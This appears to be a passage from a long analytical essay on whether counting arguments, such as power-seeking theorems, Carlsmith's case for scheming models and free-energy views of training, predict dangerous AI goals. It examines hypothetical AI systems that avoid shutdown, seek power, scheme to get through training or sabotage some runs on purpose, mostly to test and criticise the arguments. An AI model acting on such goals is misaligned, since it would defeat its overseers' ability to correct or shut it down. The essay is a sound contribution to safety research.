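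Counting this way gives each order the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some reward functions in an orbit may be more likely than others, and note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Suppose training gives shutdown the top reward 95% of the time. The 6 orders that rank shutdown first then split 95% of the probability evenly, and the other 18 split the remaining 5%. Each of the 6 is 57 times as likely as each of the 18, and staying on is optimal only 5% of the time.

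| Chance that shutdown gets the top reward | Chance that staying on is optimal | Orders for staying on and for shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (equal weights) | 75% | 18 and 6 |
| 95% | 5% | 18 and 6 |
| 1% | 99% | 18 and 6 |

The theorem is true in every row. The last row might describe an agent trained only on tasks that it can't do while switched off. Getting a probability from the theorem requires knowing how training distributes rewards or goals, which the theorem doesn't specify.

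### How this resembles a gas

The count is much the same as with the four coins. Staying on can lead to three end states, while shutdown leads to one. If every possibility has equal weight, staying on is optimal for 75% of orders, and that share grows as rooms are added. With 99 rooms, it would be 99%.

But a gas keeps moving from one arrangement to another, while each of the 24 orders describes a different possible robot, and one robot doesn't turn into another. A robot that values shutdown most will not drift toward valuing a room just because more of the orders rank a room first.

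The equal weighting of reward functions also has less justification than the measure physicists usually use for the conditions of a gas. Physicists have some reason to use their measure, because the laws of motion leave it unchanged over time, but nothing similar supports weighting reward functions equally.

The theorem doesn't depend on physics, so no discovery about gases could refute it, which makes it safer than a loose analogy. For the same reason, the success of the second law is no evidence that real agents will behave as the count suggests.

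### Agents that fall short of the optimum

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that agents are optimal. It considers any procedure that turns settings, such as a reward function, into a choice. Suppose that whenever the settings lead to outcome set A, there are n ways of permuting them that lead to outcome set B instead, and that these never produce the same settings twice. The procedure is then retargetable from A to B, and in each orbit (a set of settings that are all permutations of one another), at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A.

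In the robot example, n is 3. Six orders favor shutdown by giving it the top reward. Swapping that reward with each of the three rooms' rewards in turn produces 18 different orders that favor staying on. The earlier theorems guaranteed only that at least as many orders favor staying on as favor shutdown.

Many procedures are retargetable, including a simple learner that tries each action for a while and then sticks with the one that seemed best. Choosing an end state at random also qualifies, and it leaves the robot on 75% of the time. A procedure that always picks shutdown, whatever its settings, is not retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli list this as a case where their results don't apply. An AI system trained to accept shutdown regardless of its task would be an example.

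The prediction can reverse depending on what one permutes. Suppose an agent has five possible moves and four of them kill it. If it chooses by rewards for the moves themselves, it dies under four fifths of the reward settings. If it chooses by rewards for final outcomes, and nearly all of these outcomes require survival, it picks the one safe move under most settings. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over final outcomes the more worrying kind and also the more useful.

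Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game full of traps in which points are rare. DQN, an early algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards it is given. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, can learn its way around the level, and changing the rewards can change where it goes. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can teach many tasks. That seems plausible for language models, since a developer can train the same base model to refuse a request or to comply with it. But developers choose the rewards, and we can't predict which ones they will choose, or how well training will match their intentions, by counting the alternatives.

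### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extend the argument to include training. They assume that an agent learns a reward function as its goal, and that this function may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behavior fit both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

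Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Since the agent never visited this state or any that follow it during training, we can shuffle their rewards without changing how well a goal fits the training data. The agent receives the shutdown reward only once, but it can receive the reward of a state it can return to many times. Each such state counts toward n if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. For a state five steps away where the agent can then remain, the visits add up to 6.6 at γ = 0.9, so it counts, but to only 0.125 at γ = 0.5, so it doesn't. If n states count, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so three such states give the familiar 3/4.

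| Work | Assumptions it drops | Assumptions it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | | A finite, fully visible environment; an optimal policy; equal weight for every reward function in an orbit |
| Turner and Tadepalli | An optimal policy | A retargetable procedure; equal weight for every setting in an orbit |
| Krakovna and Kramar | A goal drawn without regard to training | A learned goal that the agent pursues optimally; equal weight for every compatible goal; finite states and actions; no negative rewards; a high discount rate; a new situation from which no training state is reachable |

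Some of these assumptions matter more than others. If all rewards were negative, a patient agent would want to shut down as soon as possible, since every further step would reduce its total reward. The most important assumption is that compatible goals have equal weight, and CoinRun is evidence against it. The agent went to the end of the new level because it had learned something simple that carried over from training. If it had learned a random assignment of rewards to places in the level, it would probably have gone somewhere arbitrary. A trained agent's values in a new situation are usually connected to what it valued before, so shuffling them freely is not a good model of how goals generalize. Goals may still generalize badly, as they did here, but we can't use the theorem to predict in which direction.

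### Turner's later verdict

In May 2023 Turner added a note to his post about an early version of the 2021 paper, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He still considered the post beautiful and its narrow technical claims correct, but called it "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that the post gave a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning, which is consistent with his essay on reward. He added that his work with Tadepalli treats reward functions more realistically.

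The early version of the theorem assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues later removed this assumption, which made the theorem more general. The change doesn't answer Turner's complaint, which is about the difference between an optimal policy and a trained one.

A defender of the theorems can reply that optimal agents are a sensible place to start. Some learning algorithms provably reach an optimal policy if they run for long enough, and a developer whose safety plan would fail for an optimal agent should be able to explain why it would work for one that falls short of optimal. If a trained agent has a goal of its own and plans carefully to achieve it, the theorems might also apply to that goal, whatever reward was used in training. That answers Turner's complaint as long as trained agents plan in this way, but we would still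 need to know which goals they have.

People still cite the theorems to support broader claims. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, says that power-seeking is more than a hypothesis about future superintelligences, because people have proved or measured it wherever they currently can. But the paper also says that whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost is an open question.

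### From useful power to catastrophe

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the theorems support predictions of disaster. He points out that power could be useful for many goals even if not many agents pursue it, and that many agents could pursue it without permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

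His objection of premise shifting is that the theorems support the wrong step in the argument for catastrophe. That argument has to show that AI systems would try to disempower humanity, but a theorem about avoiding shutdown helps answer a later objection, that people could switch off a system that tried. This is a fair criticism of any inference from the theorems to catastrophe. It is weaker support for the claim that avoiding shutdown is harmless. A coding agent that pursues passing tests above all else and resists retraining would be a problem for its developers even if it had no goal of ruling anyone.

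Thorstad's next objection replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary large network of states. The robot can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. With the single shutdown state, the robot stayed on in 75% of cases. If it can instead choose among nine Dreamland states and the three rooms, then with equal weights the top reward is in Dreamland 9 times out of 12, so the robot leaves the world alone in 75% of cases.

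If we accept this prediction, we can easily fix the danger by giving AI systems a Dreamland. We could reject it because a sensible agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, but then we are asking what the agent cares about instead of counting states. Thorstad argues that the same question then arises for the original count.

Bookkeeping can have the same effect without adding any places. Suppose the state includes a record of every button press, and the robot's two buttons keep registering presses after shutdown, though they no longer do anything. After ten more presses, there are 1,024 possible records if the robot is off. If pressing those buttons is also all the robot can do while on, there are 1,024 possible records in that case too, and the count no longer favors staying on. A defender can reply that few goals concern records of useless presses.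 I think this is correct, but it relies on knowledge of which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to hold without that knowledge.

Thorstad's last objection is that permutations are "motivationally inert". An agent acts on the values it has, and shuffled versions of those values don't affect its decisions. Suppose someone prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. One permutation of their values swaps the two. Adding blackmail and murder to the person's options multiplies the permutations that favor crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime. The permutations would matter only if training could easily have produced them, and the model doesn't include training.

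This is the same problem as in the robot example, where the count is still of some use. Suppose training gives the robot a preference for shutdown, as intended, 90% of the time, and a random order of the four rewards the other 10%. Staying on is then optimal in 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5% of cases. The 75% comes from counting the possible orders, but the count can't be used to estimate how often training leaves the order to chance.

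Thorstad expects it to be small for capable systems, partly because language models understand moral reasons well. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused and explained why. This is weak evidence, because a model may not act on a task the way it answers a question. Experiments on shutdown and power-seeking are more relevant.

### Random desires without the usual list

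In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad disputes and asks what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He finds that the agent would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance and toward keeping its present desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that such agents may favor keeping options open. But Gallow concludes that we shouldn't expect the agent to choose most of the goals on Bostrom's list, including survival and acquiring resources, more often than not.

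An example shows the bias against chance. An agent chooses among two certain outcomes and a coin toss between two others, and it assigns each of the four outcomes a random value between 0 and 1. The value of the coin toss is an average of two numbers, so it is less often extreme, and the coin toss is the best option only 29% of the time instead of a third. This bias is too small to predict much.

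Gallow also questions whether disempowering people would keep options open, since it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* challenges his finding about desires and argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

Defenders of instrumental convergence can object that a single choice among unrelated outcomes doesn't test their thesis. Resources and survival are supposed to be valuable because they improve an agent's later choices, so a model that tests the thesis has to include an action that does this, such as the robot entering the corridor. Real opportunities to gain power may resemble the corridor or may close off some options while opening others, depending on the situation.

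### When near-absolute power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to find what is right in the thesis. He replaces Markov decision processes with decision trees, which branch at choices and chance events and end in outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility. Its utilities are random in a weak sense: no outcome is favored in advance, nothing is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent among all outcomes.

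At any point in a decision tree, an agent can bring about some set of probability distributions over outcomes. On Tarsney's simplest definition, one position gives more power than another if it allows everything the other does and something more. An agent with randomly chosen goals is then more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If that position extends the set of distributions in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits the simplest definition, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death.

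Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney admits that these proofs are elementary, but they imply that an agent may give something up or take a risk to gain power. The more serious limitation is that in real choices, one option rarely offers strictly more of everything than another.

For choices that involve a tradeoff, he proves that no complete ranking by power can work. Imagine four outcomes. One position lets the agent eliminate any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns utility 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth gets an expected utility of 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that assigns 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second.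 Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants, so power can't predict the choice by itself.

The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for any utility function, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Suppose an agent values four outcomes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. If its alternative were an equal chance of each, worth 0.5 on average, it would accept up to a 50% risk of the worst outcome for a chance at absolute power. If it already expected 0.75, it would accept a risk of only about 8%. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict more about an AI system with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one in a world like ours, where many parties hold each other in check and grabbing power is dangerous.

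The objection about weights weakens this argument less than it weakens the theorems, because absolute power is at least as good as any alternative for every utility function over outcomes. Changing which goals are likely changes only how much an agent would gain from it. For example, a robot that most values shutdown and can switch itself off at any time would gain nothing.

The argument assumes that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about how they come about. An agent that wants people to make their own decisions can't get what it wants by taking those decisions away from them. Tarsney discusses aversions of this kind and suggests that, if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Developers know more than that, since they choose the training and can examine the result. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of actual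 AI systems will be anything like random.

An agent can gain power without taking it from others. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are all so accommodating that they would agree to whatever anyone suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so an AI system's pursuit of power would threaten people mainly where its goals conflict with theirs.

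## Counting possible minds to predict AI goals

The theorems about power concern what an agent would do if its goals were, in some sense, random. Another argument uses counting to predict the goals themselves:

1. A capable AI system could end up with any of an enormous number of goals.
2. If a very capable system pursued them, only a tiny fraction of these goals would be compatible with human survival.
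3. Nothing in training selects strongly enough for that fraction.
4. A capable system will therefore probably have a harmful goal.

People often support step 3 by pointing out that many goals lead to the same behavior in training. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than...*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colors, though it would most likely prefer a mixture of many such things. All of these preferences produce a red barn in training, but a much smarter AI could pursue them in very different ways.

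A commenter on the online forum LessWrong gives an explicitly thermodynamic version of the argument. The commenter claims that most possible futures are bad for humans, and that a system that doesn't explicitly share human values has arbitrary ones. If such a system is highly capable, it will steer the world into an arbitrary future, which will almost certainly be bad. The commenter compares hoping for an exception to hoping for a machine that turns the heat of a single body into work, because both are possible in principle but too improbable for people to grasp.

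This version depends on the word "arbitrary". A model that has learned from human writing and human ratings may share human values imperfectly, and the second law gives no reason to treat an imperfect copy as a random draw. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, answer a similar claim about "most possible goals" with a parody. One could say that most possible goals a coworker might have in bringing homemade cookies to the office aren't generous, but nobody concludes that the cookies are poisoned. A defender can fairly reply that we know a lot about coworkers and much less about what training puts into an AI, but the disagreement is then about training, and the number of possible goals doesn't settle it.

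### Carlsmith's argument about schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a narrower outcome. He defines a schemer as a model that understands it is in training, cares about something beyond the current episode, and seeks high reward because it expects this to bring power to itself or other AIs later. An episode is the stretch of time over which training actively pushes the model to do well. He assumes the model is already goal-directed, meaning it makes plans and carries them out.

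Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins within an episode. The argument is then:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. It has to value the coins, something that closely goes along with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can value almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, because each of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins for now.
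3. More of the possible high-reward models are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Unlike the simpler argument, this one takes into account that training selects for high reward. Carlsmith thinks the simpler one, as it stands, resembles the claim that cars are nearly impossible to build because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* compares such reasoning to a creationist argument that evolution could never have found working proteins because so few of the possible proteins work. The car and protein arguments both count the possibilities but ignore the process that selects among them.

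Carlsmith also has doubts about step 4, which seems to assume that training is equally likely to select any high-reward model. Suppose Bob ate at a restaurant in his neighborhood, which has ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant, and we know nothing about his tastes. If we give each restaurant equal weight, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 91%. If we give each cuisine equal weight, it is 50%. Training may similarly be more likely to select one class of models than another, however many members each has.

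Training can easily overcome even an enormous count of scheming goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to offset that ratio, and he understands that a very large training run might have more than a million. Those steps help only if training selects against schemers. It might, because a schemer uses computation for plotting that it could have used for the task.

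He therefore relies on what he calls the hazy counting argument, which he admits is informal. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think that training avoids it. He put the overall probability of scheming at roughly 25% for goal-directed models that understand their situation and are trained with ordinary methods, and said the number came from his gut.

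### The same count predicts that networks never generalize

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to whether trained networks generalize or memorize, a question with a known answer. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training data can do almost anything on new inputs, so there are far more ways to memorize. Step 4 then implies that training should nearly always produce a network that memorizes.

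They illustrate this with an experiment by Caballero and colleagues, who trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. A function may assign any of these sums to any pair, so there are

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828

functions in all. The training set had 992 problems. Fixing the right answers to those still leaves

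19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) ≈ 10^430,096,561

functions that fit the training data perfectly. Only one of them adds every pair correctly. If we picked one at random, we should expect it to get about one new problem in 20,000 right. The share of functions that get more than half of them right is so small that Belrose and Pope's software rounded it to zero. Yet trained networks do generalize to new problems.

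Neural networks can represent functions that fit their training data but fail on new data. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained a network to behave this way and found many settings of its weights with nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on new data, where guessing gives 50%. Some of these settings were close to the one that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data. Counting functions would also lead us to expect larger networks to generalize worse, since they can represent more functions, but Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better.

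Alex Turner makes the same objection, though he co-wrote the theorems about power. He thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the space of weights leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting functions. He also limits his conclusion to models that have been pretrained and lightly trained on human feedback. It doesn't cover systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously, and developers now do a lot of this training.

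Belrose and Pope go further and put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of the counting argument can't justify that number, because a worthless argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, and discarding it leaves us with whatever probability the other evidence supports. They offer some other evidence, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behavior drastically on noticing a subtle cue. But they present this evidence only briefly, and it would need much more support to justify such a low probability.

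### Counting parameters instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replies that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training selects settings of a network's parameters, and many settings can compute the same function. In his example, only one straight line fits a set of points, but a huge number of programs draw that line, because adding comments and other useless material to the simplest program doesn't change what it does.

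Suppose every program is 10 bits long, and a simple rule needs only the first 3. The other 7 bits can take any values, so 128 programs carry out the simple rule. Suppose 100 other rules also fit the data, but each needs all 10 bits and so has only one program. The simple rule is then only 1 of 101 rules, but it has 128 of the 228 programs, or 56%. In the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one participant explains that, in general, if each bit of a program is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a program's weight halves with every extra bit it needs. Weighting bit values equally therefore gives simple rules much more weight than complex ones.

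So counting doesn't always predict memorization, but we still need to know whether a count over parameters favors harmful goals. One commenter argues that it does, because a specification such as "the goal is", followed by whatever random bits come next, is shorter than one that spells out "the goal is helpfulness".

In that argument, a network has a slot for a goal, which training leaves unfilled. Belrose and Pope doubt that training creates such slots, since machinery that could serve any goal takes a lot of resources to maintain. They regard goals as descriptions of patterns in behavior. Carlsmith answers that some goals do explain behavior. People book flights to New York because they want to go there, and a model could represent a goal and plan for it in the same way. This seems right, but it doesn't make the goal's content random. A model's goals would have causes in its training, just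 as a traveler's wish to go to New York usually has causes in the rest of their life.

It would also be wrong to claim that only one arrangement of weights produces an honest model, while countless arrangements produce a scheming one. If a layer has 1,000 interchangeable neurons, we can reorder them, along with their connections, in more than 10^2,567 ways without changing what the network computes. Honest and scheming networks of the same shape both have these reorderings, so the reorderings roughly cancel when we compare the two. The comparison then depends on how precisely the weights must be set for each kind of behavior. Hubinger agrees that nobody understands the space of parameters well enough to do this count effectively, and says he is more optimistic about experiments.

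### Does more training data help?

The CoinRun agent, which learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, provides a small test. When researchers put the coin in random places in just a few percent of training episodes, the agent learned to go for the coin. An astronomical number of strange policies still fit the new data, but training didn't produce one of them.

A defender of the counting argument can reply that this works only because the CoinRun agent can't scheme. Each new training problem eliminates the memorizers that get it wrong, but not a schemer that answers correctly in order to survive training, so the variety of scheming goals remains however much data the developers add. This difference between scheming and memorization is real, and it is the best reason not to treat the addition example as decisive. However, it shows only that ordinary data might not remove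 a schemer, not that training is likely to produce one.

### Arguments that don't need the count

Carlsmith also points out that Belrose and Pope didn't address all the arguments in his report. Two of them depend on the path that training takes. In one, a model picks up a long-term goal early on because pursuing it happens to earn reward. When the model later learns that it is in training, that goal gives it a reason to scheme. In the other, the model understands its situation first. Gradient descent then changes its goal toward one that earns more reward, and the nearest such goal may be a long-term one that motivates scheming.

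The variety of goals that could motivate scheming makes both stories more plausible, but neither requires every goal to be equally likely. However, training penalizes a long-term goal whenever the model sacrifices reward now for something later. In the second story, each of many tiny changes to the weights also has to improve the reward, and a partly formed scheming motive might not improve it at all. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but doesn't think it rules the story out, since people once made a similar objection to the evolution of eyes.

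He also questions how much it should reassure us that the counting argument fails to predict that neural networks generalize. If Bob went golfing last week in a city with many more movie theaters than golf courses, that tells us little about which restaurant he chose. We can learn about scheming from the fact that networks generalize only if we identify which properties training favors and show that schemers lack them. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but a schemer might have a simpler goal than an honest model and need more complicated reasoning, so it isn't clear which is simpler overall. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about what training favors would make the count much less important.

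### Counting as a way to express ignorance

Others defend the count as a statement about our uncertainty. On this view, we spread our belief over the possible goals because we don't know which ones a given training setup yields. This doesn't require believing that training picks goals at random.

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post, uses Bertrand's paradox to show why it is difficult to predict AI goals by counting possible minds. In the paradox, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random inside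 the circle. Each method expresses ignorance by giving equal weight to all the options we choose among.

One commenter objects that there is a fact about what AI training produces, even if we don't know it. The commenter adds that friendly goals would make up a very small part of almost any space of possibilities unless we deliberately built them in. The post's author replies that, of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction produce one with legs. Evolution makes legs anyway, because they are useful to many animals. The two sides disagree about whether training makes friendliness common in a similar way.

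The commenter is right that ignorance doesn't justify a probability of 50% either. But in the commenter's own example, which uses numbers invented for illustration, the odds are astronomically bad for a random network and about even after pretraining and post-training. The commenter says that almost all the work is in estimating what training does. The count is a good reason not to assume without evidence that a model has the intended goal, but it can't provide the near certainty we have about how a gas will behave.

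### Where the measure comes from

If a box contains 100 gas molecules, the chance of finding all of them in the left half is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, the same ratio as in Carlsmith's example. Physicists trust this number because the molecules' motion carries the gas through a huge number of arrangements without favoring any small group of them, and because experiments confirm what the count predicts. The dynamics justify giving each arrangement equal weight, and our ignorance of where each molecule is would not be enough to justify it.

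The number no longer applies if someone pushes in a piston. Slowly compressing the 100 molecules into the left half at 300 kelvin takes about

100 kT ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules

of work, and the molecules then stay there for as long as the piston does. Training is more like the compressed gas than the free one, because the loss or the reward pushes on the weights at every step. To predict the result, we need to know where it pushes.

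For a trained network, we can write the odds of a harmful goal as

odds = (N_harmful / N_harmless) × (w_harmful / w_harmless)

where each N is a number of possible parameter settings and each w is the average probability that training ends at one of them. If harmful settings are 2¹⁰⁰ times as numerous but each is 2¹¹⁰ times less likely, the odds of a harmful goal are only 1 to 1,024. The counting argument offers a guess at the first ratio and assumes that the second is 1.

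The second ratio depends on the starting weights, the data and the update rule. Developers draw the starting weights for pretraining from a known random distribution, which provides a probability measure that doesn't rest on ignorance. Some evidence also suggests that the volume of parameter space computing a function predicts how often training finds that function. Post-training, however, starts from one particular base model, so the ratio at that stage depends on which goals training can reach from that model.

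Researchers could estimate the odds directly by repeating post-training many times with different random seeds, then testing each model in situations where the intended goal and its rivals lead to different behavior. If none of 100 models showed a harmful goal, the rate would probably be below 3%. This would work better for simple mistakes like the one in CoinRun than for schemers, which might recognize the test.

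### A count that predicts incoherence

The same style of reasoning can support the opposite conclusion. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently, without any stable goal. They expect inconsistency partly because systems that optimize a fixed objective have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems (systems that change over time according to a rule). A random draw has zero probability of landing in a set of measure zero, such as a single point on a line.

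| What gets equal weight | What the count predicts |
|---|---|
| Possible goals | A harmful goal |
| Functions that fit the training data | Memorization without generalization |
| Bits of a program | Simple functions, and so generalization |
| Dynamical systems | No stable goal at all |

The argument from measure zero has the same gap as the argument for harmful goals. Systems that add four-digit numbers correctly are also extremely rare among all dynamical systems, yet people train networks to do it. A system can also be dangerous without optimizing perfectly, and the set of systems that come close to optimizing doesn't have measure zero. Hägele and colleagues, whose experiments are better evidence than this argument, offer it as motivation and say they haven't investigated the mechanism.

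They ran models on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by total error. For example, if a model always gives the same wrong answer, its incoherence is 0%. If it gives that wrong answer in half of its runs and the right one in the other half, its incoherence is 50% on one of the paper's measures.

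The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters. They answered science and general-knowledge questions, fixed software bugs and answered questions about AI safety. In all of these settings, incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much more incoherent but about equally accurate. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers in almost every run when asked about being disconnected.

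The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was inconsistent. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced its variance in proportion to the number of answers, without changing the bias. Averaging is harder for agents, because they often can't undo an action and try again.

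Part of the rise in incoherence with model size may come from how incoherence is calculated. If a model gives the same wrong answer in a share p of its runs and the right answer in the rest, its incoherence is 1 − p. A model that improves from 90% wrong to 50% wrong therefore goes from 10% to 50% incoherent, even though it has become more reliable. This can't easily explain the difference between long and short attempts, since their accuracy was similar.

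The measure can also miss a coherent harmful goal. A model that deliberately sabotages one run in ten and does the task correctly in the others would have an incoherence of 90%. More importantly, the tasks had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives matched reasonably well what people wanted. They worry that if an objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models become more capable, because better training reduces the other errors but makes the model follow the wrong objective more closely.

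## Training as settling into a free-energy minimum

Counting possible minds leaves out how strongly training favors some of them over others. Physicists studying matter use free energy to weigh the number of possible arrangements against the energy of each. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, has proposed thinking about alignment in the same way.

### Two pulls

In his picture, any process of selection or learning combines an "entropic" pull toward whatever is typical among the possibilities with an "energetic" pull toward whatever the process favors. In air, for example, random motion spreads molecules upward, gravity draws them down, and the density at each height depends on both. In AI training, the entropic pull is toward a random mind from the space of possible minds, and the energetic pull is toward minds that behave well in training. Pessimists expect the entropic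 pull to decide what an AI does in unfamiliar situations, while optimists expect the energetic pull to decide it. A few extreme optimists think typical minds are friendly anyway.

One reader replied that free energy and entropy are needlessly complicated metaphors here, because they don't indicate how strong either pull is. Gietelink Oldenziel conceded that the physics terms had probably confused people, and offered "complexity–accuracy tradeoff" instead. But he denied using a metaphor. He suspects that some elaboration of a formula by the statistician Sumio Watanabe describes these tendencies numerically.

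Other readers objected that most worries about AI goals don't involve random drift. If a stock-trading program earns the most by manipulating the market, the training signal itself favors manipulation. One of them added that even deterministic training could be dangerous, since the result may be random only in the sense that we don't know it in advance.

### Where free energy is literal

In Bayesian learning, free energy has an exact meaning. A Bayesian learner doesn't pick one setting of a network's weights. It starts with a prior probability φ(w) for every setting w, then multiplies it by the probability that this setting gave to the data. Since the loss is a negative log probability, n data points with an average loss of L(w) contribute a factor of exp(−nL(w)). The result is the posterior distribution:

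p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nL(w))

This is a Boltzmann distribution with nL as the energy and a temperature of 1, weighted by the prior. To compare two solutions, we add up the unnormalized probability in the region around each one. If this total is Z, the region's free energy is F = −ln Z, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable.

F depends on how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. Watanabe's singular learning theory shows that, in the simplest case, this volume shrinks as a power of ε:

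V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below ε when w is within √ε of zero, so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. At ε = 0.0001, the first solution has a volume of 0.02 and the second 0.2. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains λ as the number of extra bits needed to describe a solution each time we halve a small permitted error. A lower λ therefore means a simpler solution.

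In a statistical model where every parameter has its own effect on the predictions, λ is half the number of parameters. In a neural network, it can be much lower because many changes to the weights don't affect the predictions. For example, if the network multiplies a neuron's output by zero, the weights leading into that neuron can take any values.

Watanabe's formula follows from the volume law in two steps. A setting whose loss is well over 1/n above the solution's has lost nearly all its probability, because exp(−nε) is tiny when ε is much larger than 1/n. Most of the region's probability therefore comes from a volume of about c n^(−λ), and each setting in it has a factor of about exp(−nL). Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives

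F ≈ nL + λ ln n

plus terms that grow more slowly. In the physical formula F = E − TS, nL is the energy E, and the entropy S is the logarithm of the volume, −λ ln n. The energy grows in proportion to the data, but the entropy term grows only with its logarithm.

### A crossover

Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A, but a learning coefficient 5 higher. B gains 0.001n from its better fit and loses 5 ln n from its complexity. These are equal when

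n / ln n = 5 / 0.001 = 5,000

which gives an n of about 54,500.

| Data points | B's gain from lower loss | B's cost from higher λ | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 46.1 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ to 1 for A |
| 50,000 | 50 | 54.1 | 60 to 1 for A |
| 60,000 | 60 | 55.0 | 150 to 1 for B |
| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ to 1 for B |

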